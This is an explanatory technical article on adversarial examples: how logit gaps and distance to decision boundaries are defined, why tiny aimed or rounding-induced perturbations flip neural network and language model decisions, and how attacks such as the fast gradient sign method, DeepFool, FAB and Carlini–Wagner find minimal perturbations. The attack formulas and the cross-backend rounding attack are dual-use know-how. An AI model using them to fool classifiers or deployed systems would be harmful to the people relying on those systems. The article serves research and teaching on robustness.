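# Near-boundary adversarial optimisation: why small numerical perturbations flip the decisions of neural networks, and how this is measured

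## What is a decision boundary, and when is an input close to it?

Near-boundary adversarial optimisation is the search for inputs on which a neural network's two best scores are almost equal. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, whose constants (the weights) come from training on examples. Many networks are used to select one option from a set, such as a label for an image or the next piece of text in a language model. The network computes a score for every option, and the software takes the highest. If the top two scores are nearly equal, a very small disturbance can reverse their order, which changes the answer to a different option even though the scores have barely changed.

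The disturbance can be a deliberate edit to the input or a rounding difference between two graphics cards (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). Security researchers mostly study deliberate edits, while people who run language models encounter rounding differences when the same prompt produces different text on different hardware. Understanding either kind takes the same small amount of mathematics and some facts about how computers store numbers.

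### Scores, gaps and ties

A network's input is a vector, or list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. For each of $K$ classes, the network computes a raw score called a logit, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Most networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{f_i} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. This preserves the ranking of the classes, and because every class has the same divisor, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate the logit gap $g(x)$, the largest logit minus the second largest, from a language model's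 stored log-probabilities. The gap is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of 0.1 nats makes the top class about 1.1 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 5 nats makes it about 150 times as probable.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $g(x) = 0$. With more than two classes, only a tie for the highest score counts, since a tie between third and fourth place doesn't affect the decision. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call an input with such a tie a flip point and treat the prediction there as undefined. Software still has to return a result, and at one exact tie that Cooper and colleagues found in a language model, the routine returned the candidate with the lower index number.

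Some authors calculate the margin by subtracting from the score of the correct class instead of the winning class. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) does this, so its margin is negative wherever the network is wrong. Subtracting from the winning score doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it also works for wrong answers, which can flip as easily as right ones.

Suppose every logit moves by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the top logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$, which shrinks the gap $g$ between them by $2\varepsilon$. The decision therefore stays the same as long as $\varepsilon < g/2$. *FragileFlow* (2026) contains a short proof. The bound is cautious because, if the top two logits move in the same direction, the gap changes only by the difference between their shifts.

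### From a gap to a distance

The gap is a difference between scores. The distance to the boundary is a length in the space of inputs, namely the size of the smallest change to $x$ that produces a tie. To speak of size one has to choose a norm. For a change $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$, the two common ones are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

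The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on a picture lets every colour value change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

The other ingredient is the gradient $\nabla g(x)$, a vector whose $i$-th entry is the rate at which $g$ changes when only $x_i$ changes. For a small $\delta$,

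$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Reaching the boundary means making the right-hand side zero, so the change must satisfy $\nabla g(x) \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. What remains is to find the smallest $\delta$ that does this.

A change of size 1 can alter the dot product by at most a fixed amount, the dual norm of the gradient:

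$$\|\nabla g\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \nabla g \cdot v.$$

A change of size $r$ can therefore alter $g$ by at most $r\,\|\nabla g\|_*$, and a change in the best direction achieves exactly that. To cancel a gap of $|g(x)|$ it needs

$$r = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}.$$

This is the first-order distance. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives it for all $L_p$ norms, where the dual of $L_p$ is $L_q$ with $q = p/(p-1)$. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of the absolute values. The contributions add up in this case because an L-infinity limit lets every entry change by the full amount in whichever direction helps.

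Take a network with two inputs and two classes, and let $g$ keep its sign, positive for class 1 and negative for class 2:

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5, \qquad x = (1.2,\ 0.4).$$

The gap is $3.6 + 1.6 - 5 = 0.2$, so the predicted class is 1. The gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, with L2 norm $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the L2 distance to the boundary is $0.2 / 5 = 0.04$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is $\delta = (-0.024, -0.032)$, which points directly opposite the gradient. It moves the input to $(1.176, 0.368)$, where the gap is $3.528 + 1.472 - 5 = 0$.

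For the L-infinity distance, the denominator is $3 + 4 = 7$, and $0.2 / 7 \approx 0.029$, so both entries drop by 0.029. The straight-line length of this change is 0.0404, slightly more than the first change's 0.04, but neither entry has to move as far as 0.032. Which change counts as smallest depends on the norm, so a distance is hard to interpret unless its norm is given.

### A small gap is not a short distance

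A larger gap does not necessarily mean that an input is farther from the boundary. Multiplying the example's $g$ by ten raises the gap at $x$ from 0.2 to 2, but it also raises the slope from 5 to 50, so the L2 distance is still 0.04. Elsayed and colleagues point out that, for linear classifiers in general, rescaling the weights changes the scores but not the boundary. A smaller gap can also occur at a greater distance. The function $h(x) = 0.03x_1 + 0.04x_2 - 0.032$ has a gap of only 0.02 at the same $x$, a tenth of the original, but its slope is 0.05, so its boundary is 0.4 away, ten times as far.

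With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up, so the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest distance over all rival classes. Suppose the runner-up's score trails the winner's by 0.2, and the difference between the two scores has slope 5. A third class trails by 0.3, but its difference from the winner has slope 30. Dividing each gap by its slope puts the boundary with the runner-up 0.04 away and the boundary with the third class 0.01 away.

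For a deep network, the first-order formula is only an approximation because the gradient changes from point to point, and computing the exact distance is intractable in general. The gap requires no extra computation once the network has made a prediction, so it would be a convenient substitute for the distance if the two were closely related. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, using image classifiers trained to resist attack. They estimated the L-infinity distance for each of 10,000 test images, using an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, and compared it with the gap. The two correlated strongly in most of the models, up to 0.86, but the correlation was clearly weaker in two models, even though these had also been trained for robustness.

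If the gap can never change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, an input with gap $g$ lies at least $g/L$ from the boundary. A large gap therefore guarantees some distance, but a small gap doesn't establish whether the input is near or far. Ngnawé and colleagues note that one input can have a smaller gap than another and still lie further from the boundary, so whether the gap ranks inputs correctly by distance has to be checked for each model.

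### How computers store the scores

The explanation so far has assumed exact numbers. A computer stores most numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent for the scale and a fraction for the digits. Because the fraction has a fixed length, the format can represent only some numbers, and the computer rounds every result to one of them. Three floating-point formats matter for neural networks.

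| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Step just above 1 | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 has the same number of exponent bits as FP32, and so the same range, but it stores fewer digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of storing 1.00012 in FP32, FP16 and BF16. FP32 is off by about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round the number to 1.

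The step from one representable number to the next is called the unit in the last place, or ULP. It doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two, so a distance in ULPs is relative to the size of the numbers. In FP32, for example, 1 and 1.0000001 are one ULP apart, and so are 10,000,000 and 10,000,001 (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*). ULPs are useful for measuring near-ties because doubling all the logits doubles both the gap between the top two and the step size, so the number of steps between them stays the same.

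A count of ULPs is only meaningful if the format is known. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), one BF16 step equals $2^{16}$, or 65,536, FP32 ULPs, and one FP16 step equals $2^{13}$, or 8,192. In its measurements, running a model in FP16 with a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together) shifted the model's internal values by a median of 24,576 FP32 ULPs, which is only three FP16 steps.

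BF16's coarse steps matter a good deal for logits, because a BF16 logit between 16 and 32 can only change in steps of 0.125. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities of the leading candidates at a point where two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of 0.125 nats. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. If the logits lay between 16 and 32, one rounding step in one of them would be enough to explain the flip.

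### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as a residual stream, in which every token position has a running vector that each layer adds to twice. Attention first gathers information from the current and earlier positions, weights it by relevance and adds the mixture. The feed-forward block then handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a whole layer as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}}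 + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$, where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one logit for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the token with the largest logit, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

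Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixel values can, so the distance formula can't be applied directly to text, but it can be applied to the vectors inside the model. Elsayed and colleagues replace the input $x$ with the activations of any chosen layer and measure the distance to the boundary from there. The formula is exact for the final rescaled vector $h$, because the only remaining step is linear. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unembedding vectors of the top two tokens, the gap is $h \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$ (plus a constant in models that have one), and its slope is the dual norm of $w_1 - w_2$.

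Cooper and colleagues recorded the gap at 2.6 million positions in text generated by three models. The median gap was large, between 4 and 19 nats depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Whether those positions are near-ties depends on the size of the disturbance. Switching between GPU types shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats in BF16, and by a few hundred-thousandths of a nat when the arithmetic ran in FP32, so a gap of 0.01 nats could easily be reversed in BF16 but is quite safe with FP32 arithmetic.

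### Two kinds of disturbance

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ changes the network's input but not its computation. An attacker chooses $\delta$, usually under a size limit, so that $f(x + \delta)$ and $f(x)$ have different highest-scoring classes. The altered input $x + \delta$ is called an adversarial example. Because the attacker can search for the most effective direction, the relevant measure is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

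A numerical deviation changes the computation but not the input. Two machines can add the same numbers in a different order, round differently, and so compute two slightly different functions, $f_A$ and $f_B$, from the same weights. Nobody chooses the direction of this difference. It flips the decision only if it reduces the gap by more than the gap's size, so the slope of the gap with respect to the input doesn't matter here.

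Each machine has its own decision boundary, and the inputs at risk are those in the thin strip between the two boundaries, where the machines give different labels. The width of the strip depends on the slope, which is 5 in the worked example. If the second machine computes every gap 0.000001 too low, its boundary is $0.000001 / 5 = 0.0000002$ away from the first. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit picture are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, some 20,000 times the width of the strip, so a picture not chosen for the purpose will almost never fall inside it. Möller and colleagues nevertheless searched close to the boundary and found valid 8-bit pictures that receive conflicting labels from different backends (the libraries that carry out the arithmetic). In that attack, the adversary chooses only the input, and rounding flips the decision.

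## Why can a change too small to notice alter a decision?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an image classifier with a high test score can change its answer after an edit that people can hardly see. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every picture in every network they studied. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled one set of altered pictures as ostriches, regardless of what they showed. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented a gradient-based way to evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier) in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

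Random changes are far less effective than aimed ones. Szegedy and colleagues raised the error rate of one small network for handwritten digits to 100% with aimed changes of about 0.058 per pixel. In the same network, random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 raised the error rate to only 5%.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every input, much as there is a fraction close to every real number. Random noise would then almost never hit one. But the location of such isolated pockets should depend on chance details of each network's training, and the same experiments showed that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations made for the first network, enlarged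 to 0.1 per pixel, caused 43% errors in the second, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear classifier with the gap $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel value. A change $\eta$ to the picture alters the gap by $w \cdot \eta$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raise every value that has a negative one. In symbols, $\eta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and

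$$w \cdot \eta = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

If the picture has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the gap falls by $\varepsilon m n$. The drop therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, so its typical size is $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. If all the weights have the same size $m$, that is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is smaller than the aimed effect by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the factor is about 388. (Unequal weights reduce it somewhat. For weights that follow a bell curve it is about 310.)

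If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is one brightness step, 1/255, the aimed change moves the gap by 5.9 nats. That is enough to overturn a decision in which the top class was more than 300 times as probable as the second. The random change typically moves the gap by 0.015 nats, enough to overturn only a near-tie.

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given input the gradient plays the same role. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that rises as a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a lower probability. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

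$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

With two classes and a correct prediction, the usual loss is $J = \log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap. The loss rises exactly when the gap falls, so the step lowers the gap by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla g\|_1$. To first order, the decision flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $g / \|\nabla g\|_1$, which is the L-infinity distance to the boundary.

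A single straight step often changes a deep network's answer, which would be unlikely if the network were highly non-linear at this scale. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, the step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a photograph, a step of about one brightness level changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the effect doesn't require depth.

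Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on randomly disturbed digits would protect networks. The attack still succeeded 86.2% of the time after training with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples. When they moved an input steadily along the attack direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later reported that one small perturbation can fool a network on most natural images and also works on other networks. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. The direction of the change seems to matter much more than the exact point where it lands.

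One objection to the linear account is that many networks are exactly linear only within small regions, separated by kinks where the slope changes. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared pictures with their fast-gradient versions and found that the two lay in different linear regions, with more kinks along the attack direction than along random ones. The paper presents this as a refutation, but that seems to me too strong a verdict on the whole account, because a kink barely weakens the argument if the slope is much the same on both sides.

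In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) found that the gradient usually gives a good direction towards the decision boundary but a poor estimate of its distance. In a small network that separates ships from planes, the first-order formula underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 for the nearest inputs and by 20 or more for some others. When they followed the gradient's direction until the decision changed, the distance travelled was on average only 1.06 times the shortest they could find, although for 7% of the pictures the line left the range of valid images first.

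The argument is also incomplete, because a large number of pixels doesn't make a classifier fragile if its gap grows with the number of pixels too. For example, a classifier with equal positive weights $m$ can tell all-white pictures (every value +1) from all-black ones (every value −1). The gap for a white picture with $n$ values is $mn$, and an aimed change of $\varepsilon$ per value lowers it by $\varepsilon mn$, so $\varepsilon$ has to reach 1 before the decision flips, however large $n$ is. An input is fragile when its values line up with the weights much less well than an attacker's changes do.

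### Networks with random weights

If $w$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the products summed in $w \cdot x$ mostly cancel, and the result is typically about $\|w\|_2 \|x\|_2 / \sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the slope $\|w\|_2$ gives a distance from $x$ to the boundary of about $\|x\|_2 / \sqrt{d}$. That is 1.8% of $\|x\|_2$ for an image with 3,072 values and 0.26% for one with 150,528.

A series of theorems extends this from linear classifiers to deep networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) covers ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that for most random weights, gradient descent in small steps flips the output's sign within a distance of about $\|x\|_2 / \sqrt{d}$ of the input $x$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier theorems had traced fragility to the distribution of the data,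 showing that in certain settings every possible classifier must be fragile. Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution, including tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed why one gradient step can change a network's decision. When the input is scaled so that $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, the network's output and its slope are both of order 1 with high probability. The second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes, are only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the network behaves almost like a linear function over a step of length about 1. Because the slope hardly changes, a step of that length changes the output enough to reverse its sign.

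*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. It also showed that adversarial examples disappear if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, because a random network then computes nearly the same output for every input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covered convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. It proved that one gradient step is again enough to find an adversarial example, at essentially the smallest possible distance, but the proof assumes a fixed depth and a smooth alternative to ReLU.

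These networks are untrained, so their fragility can't come from overfitting or from quirks of a data set. The same mechanism may not operate after training, because training changes the weights to align them with the data. Bartlett and colleagues left that question open. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled each picture to length 28, which makes $\|x\|_2 / \sqrt{d}$ equal to 1, and for most pictures they found an adversarial example a few units away. That distance is of the order of magnitude expected from the theorem, but the agreement doesn't establish the cause.

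### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

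$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps a network classify images but a change too small to see can add or remove it. A faint texture that appears mostly in pictures of cats might be one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not stop a network from relying on such a texture. An adversarial perturbation would then work by adding features that people don't see but that are real evidence for the wrong class.

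If so, the perturbations should contain something worth learning. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class. They then relabelled the picture with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

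With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, each class had one fixed wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would then get every ordinary photograph wrong, but the new network still scored 43.7%. The result also suggests that adversarial examples carry over between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

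The harsher version, which uses fixed wrong classes, answers one of the later objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that when the wrong classes are random, some visible evidence for the new label can leak into the altered pictures. When the wrong classes are fixed, visible evidence mostly counts against the right answer.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, unperturbed and labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. In his view, the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the second network partly copies the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they would expect this copying, since the first network's useful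 features are the only thing available to copy.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the features account can't cover every case. He built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately, still answered correctly. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard iterative attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A new network trained on the perturbed images also learned almost nothing about the real classes. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, against 23.7% with the standard attack. This counts against Wallace's reading too, because these training labels also came from a trained network.

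Nakkiran then returned to black and white pictures, adding a little pixel noise and reversing 10% of the labels. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to each pixel value on this task. Changes of 0.01 were enough to alter the decisions of a deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the reversed labels, although the network had been robust early in training. The data here contain no fragile pattern, and the weakness comes from fitting the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

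Later work has kept both sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't draw on features of the data. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations that look like noise can reveal recognisable shapes, such as frogs, when averaged over many networks. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each network, so at least part of what remains is shared by the networks and related to the classes.

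### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation starts from the way networks store features. A vector with 512 entries has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, and the network reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product with $v_j$:

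$$v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The last sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary input activates few features, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once, choosing those whose contributions to the sum have the same sign. If 200 features each have strength 0.1 and overlap 0.05 with feature $j$, they raise its reading by 1 even when $j$ is absent. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

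*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that the conditions for superposition are common. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes more than 128,000 token logits from 4,096. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Superposition would also explain why perturbations look like noise, because an attack on one feature works through many unrelated features. Interference alone does not easily explain why a new network can learn real classes from relabelled adversarial pictures, unless the new network packs its features in a similar way to the network that was attacked.

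### Evidence from transformers

Most of these experiments used image classifiers of older designs. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, included transformers for images and text. For text, they disturbed the vectors that represent the tokens. They studied massive activations, which are a few entries in a network's internal vectors that grow to many times the size of the rest. A ReLU neuron switches on or off when its input crosses zero. A massive activation can push that input far from zero, so a small disturbance no longer switches the neuron. During training, resistance to attack and massive activations rose at about the same time.

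To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest activations to zero and counted how many predictions survived an attack. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen activations.

| Model | Predictions surviving, no activations removed | Largest removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 39.84% | 21.88% | 38.75% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 59.38% | 1.95% | 57.30% |
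| Pythia 160M (general text) | 6.64% | 0.98% | 6.05% |

Removing the largest activations also damaged the models in general. The small GPT's accuracy without any attack fell from 63% to 26%, so some of its lost stability may come from that damage.

A network that is linear around an input is fragile there only if its slope is steep. The result here, that networks became more robust as the linear regions around their inputs grew, is therefore compatible with the explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed fragility on too much linearity.

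### Rounding has no target

None of these explanations applies directly to rounding, because nobody chooses rounding errors to reduce the gap. Let $e_i$ be the error in the $i$-th intermediate result of a computation and $u_i$ the rate at which the gap changes with that result. To first order, the gap changes by $\sum_i u_i e_i$. In the worst case, every error moves the gap in the same direction, and the size of the change is $\sum_i |u_i e_i|$. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to those of the $u_i$, most of the terms cancel and the typical size is $\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 e_i^2}$. For a million errors of equal influence, the typical change is a thousand times smaller than the worst case.

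Rounding errors aren't truly random, and some may share a bias, so the square root is a rule of thumb. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues are still consistent with it: even in BF16, switching GPU types typically moved the gap by less than a fiftieth of its median size, which normally flips only near-ties. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, and at that confidence the top class leads the runner-up by at least 3.7 nats. An aimed perturbation can therefore close a large gap and open another in favour of the wrong class.

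## How is the distance to the boundary measured?

The distance from an input $x$ with predicted class $c$ to the decision boundary is the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{l \ne c} f_l(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta),$$

where $x+\delta$ must also be a valid input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that the problem is non-convex, so a local search can settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. It is also NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

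Researchers find upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary. When an attack flips the decision, the size of its change is an upper bound, because the nearest boundary point can't be farther away than that. A lower bound comes from proving that no change below a certain size flips the decision.

A toy case with a curved boundary shows that the first-order formula can underestimate the distance. Let $g(x) = x_1x_2 - 1$ and start at $x = (2, 1)$, where the gap $g(x)$ is 1. The boundary is the curve $x_1x_2 = 1$. Here calculus can find the nearest boundary point exactly, and it is about $(1.867, 0.536)$, at an L2 distance of 0.483. The first-order formula, which divides the gap by the L2 norm of the gradient, gives only $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$, and the error can't be detected from the formula alone.

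### Stepping to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the first-order formula into an algorithm. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point $x_i$, moves to the nearest point where the approximation predicts a tie, and repeats from there:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_i).$$

In the toy case the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, and two steps almost close the gap.

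| Step | Point | Gap | Gradient | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | (0.6, 1.8) | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.787, 0.56) | 0.0005 | (0.56, 1.787) | 0.489 |

The steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02. In this example, the scaled change flips the decision at a distance of 0.499. With more than two classes, the algorithm computes the first-order distance to every rival class at each step and moves toward the closest.

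On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the picture's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool, since the fast gradient sign method doesn't try to keep the L2 norm of the change small. DeepFool's advantage was smaller against the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 3.0% for DeepFool and 3.9% for the search, and DeepFool took 0.22 seconds per picture instead of more than 7.

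DeepFool has no guarantee of finding the smallest change. Each step starts from the current point and ignores where the search began, so the path can drift sideways. The FAB attack (short for Fast Adaptive Boundary) of Croce and Hein corrects this by projecting two points onto the same linear approximation, the current one and the original input. It then takes a weighted average:

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{proj}(x_i) + \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\Big\{\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\Big\},$$

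where $d_i$ and $d_0$ are the distances of the current point and of the original from the approximate boundary. The full attack also steps slightly beyond the approximate boundary so that it crosses sooner. In the toy case, projecting the original input onto the approximation made at step 1 lands at $(1.847, 0.54)$. That point is already across the boundary and only 0.485 from the start, which shows why the pull towards the original helps.

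Whenever FAB crosses the boundary, it moves the point a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, so it follows the boundary while getting closer to the original. At the end, a short search along the line to the original removes most of the remaining excess distance. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect the result.

### Trading size against success

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), merges the size of the change and the condition for a flip into one quantity to minimise. For a chosen wrong class $t$ it is

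$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The second term measures how far the score of class $t$ is below the highest score. It becomes zero when the two tie. From there, only the size of the change matters, so moving further into class $t$ does not improve the result. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the attack never flips the decision, and if it is too large, the first steps move towards class $t$ regardless of the size of the change. The attack uses 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps, to find the smallest $c$ that flips the decision.

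Of seven candidates for the second term, the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. Its slope is tiny at a confidently classified picture and large near the boundary, so no single $c$ suits the whole path. For one of the rejected candidates, the average slope was about a millionth at the original picture and one half at the closest adversarial example.

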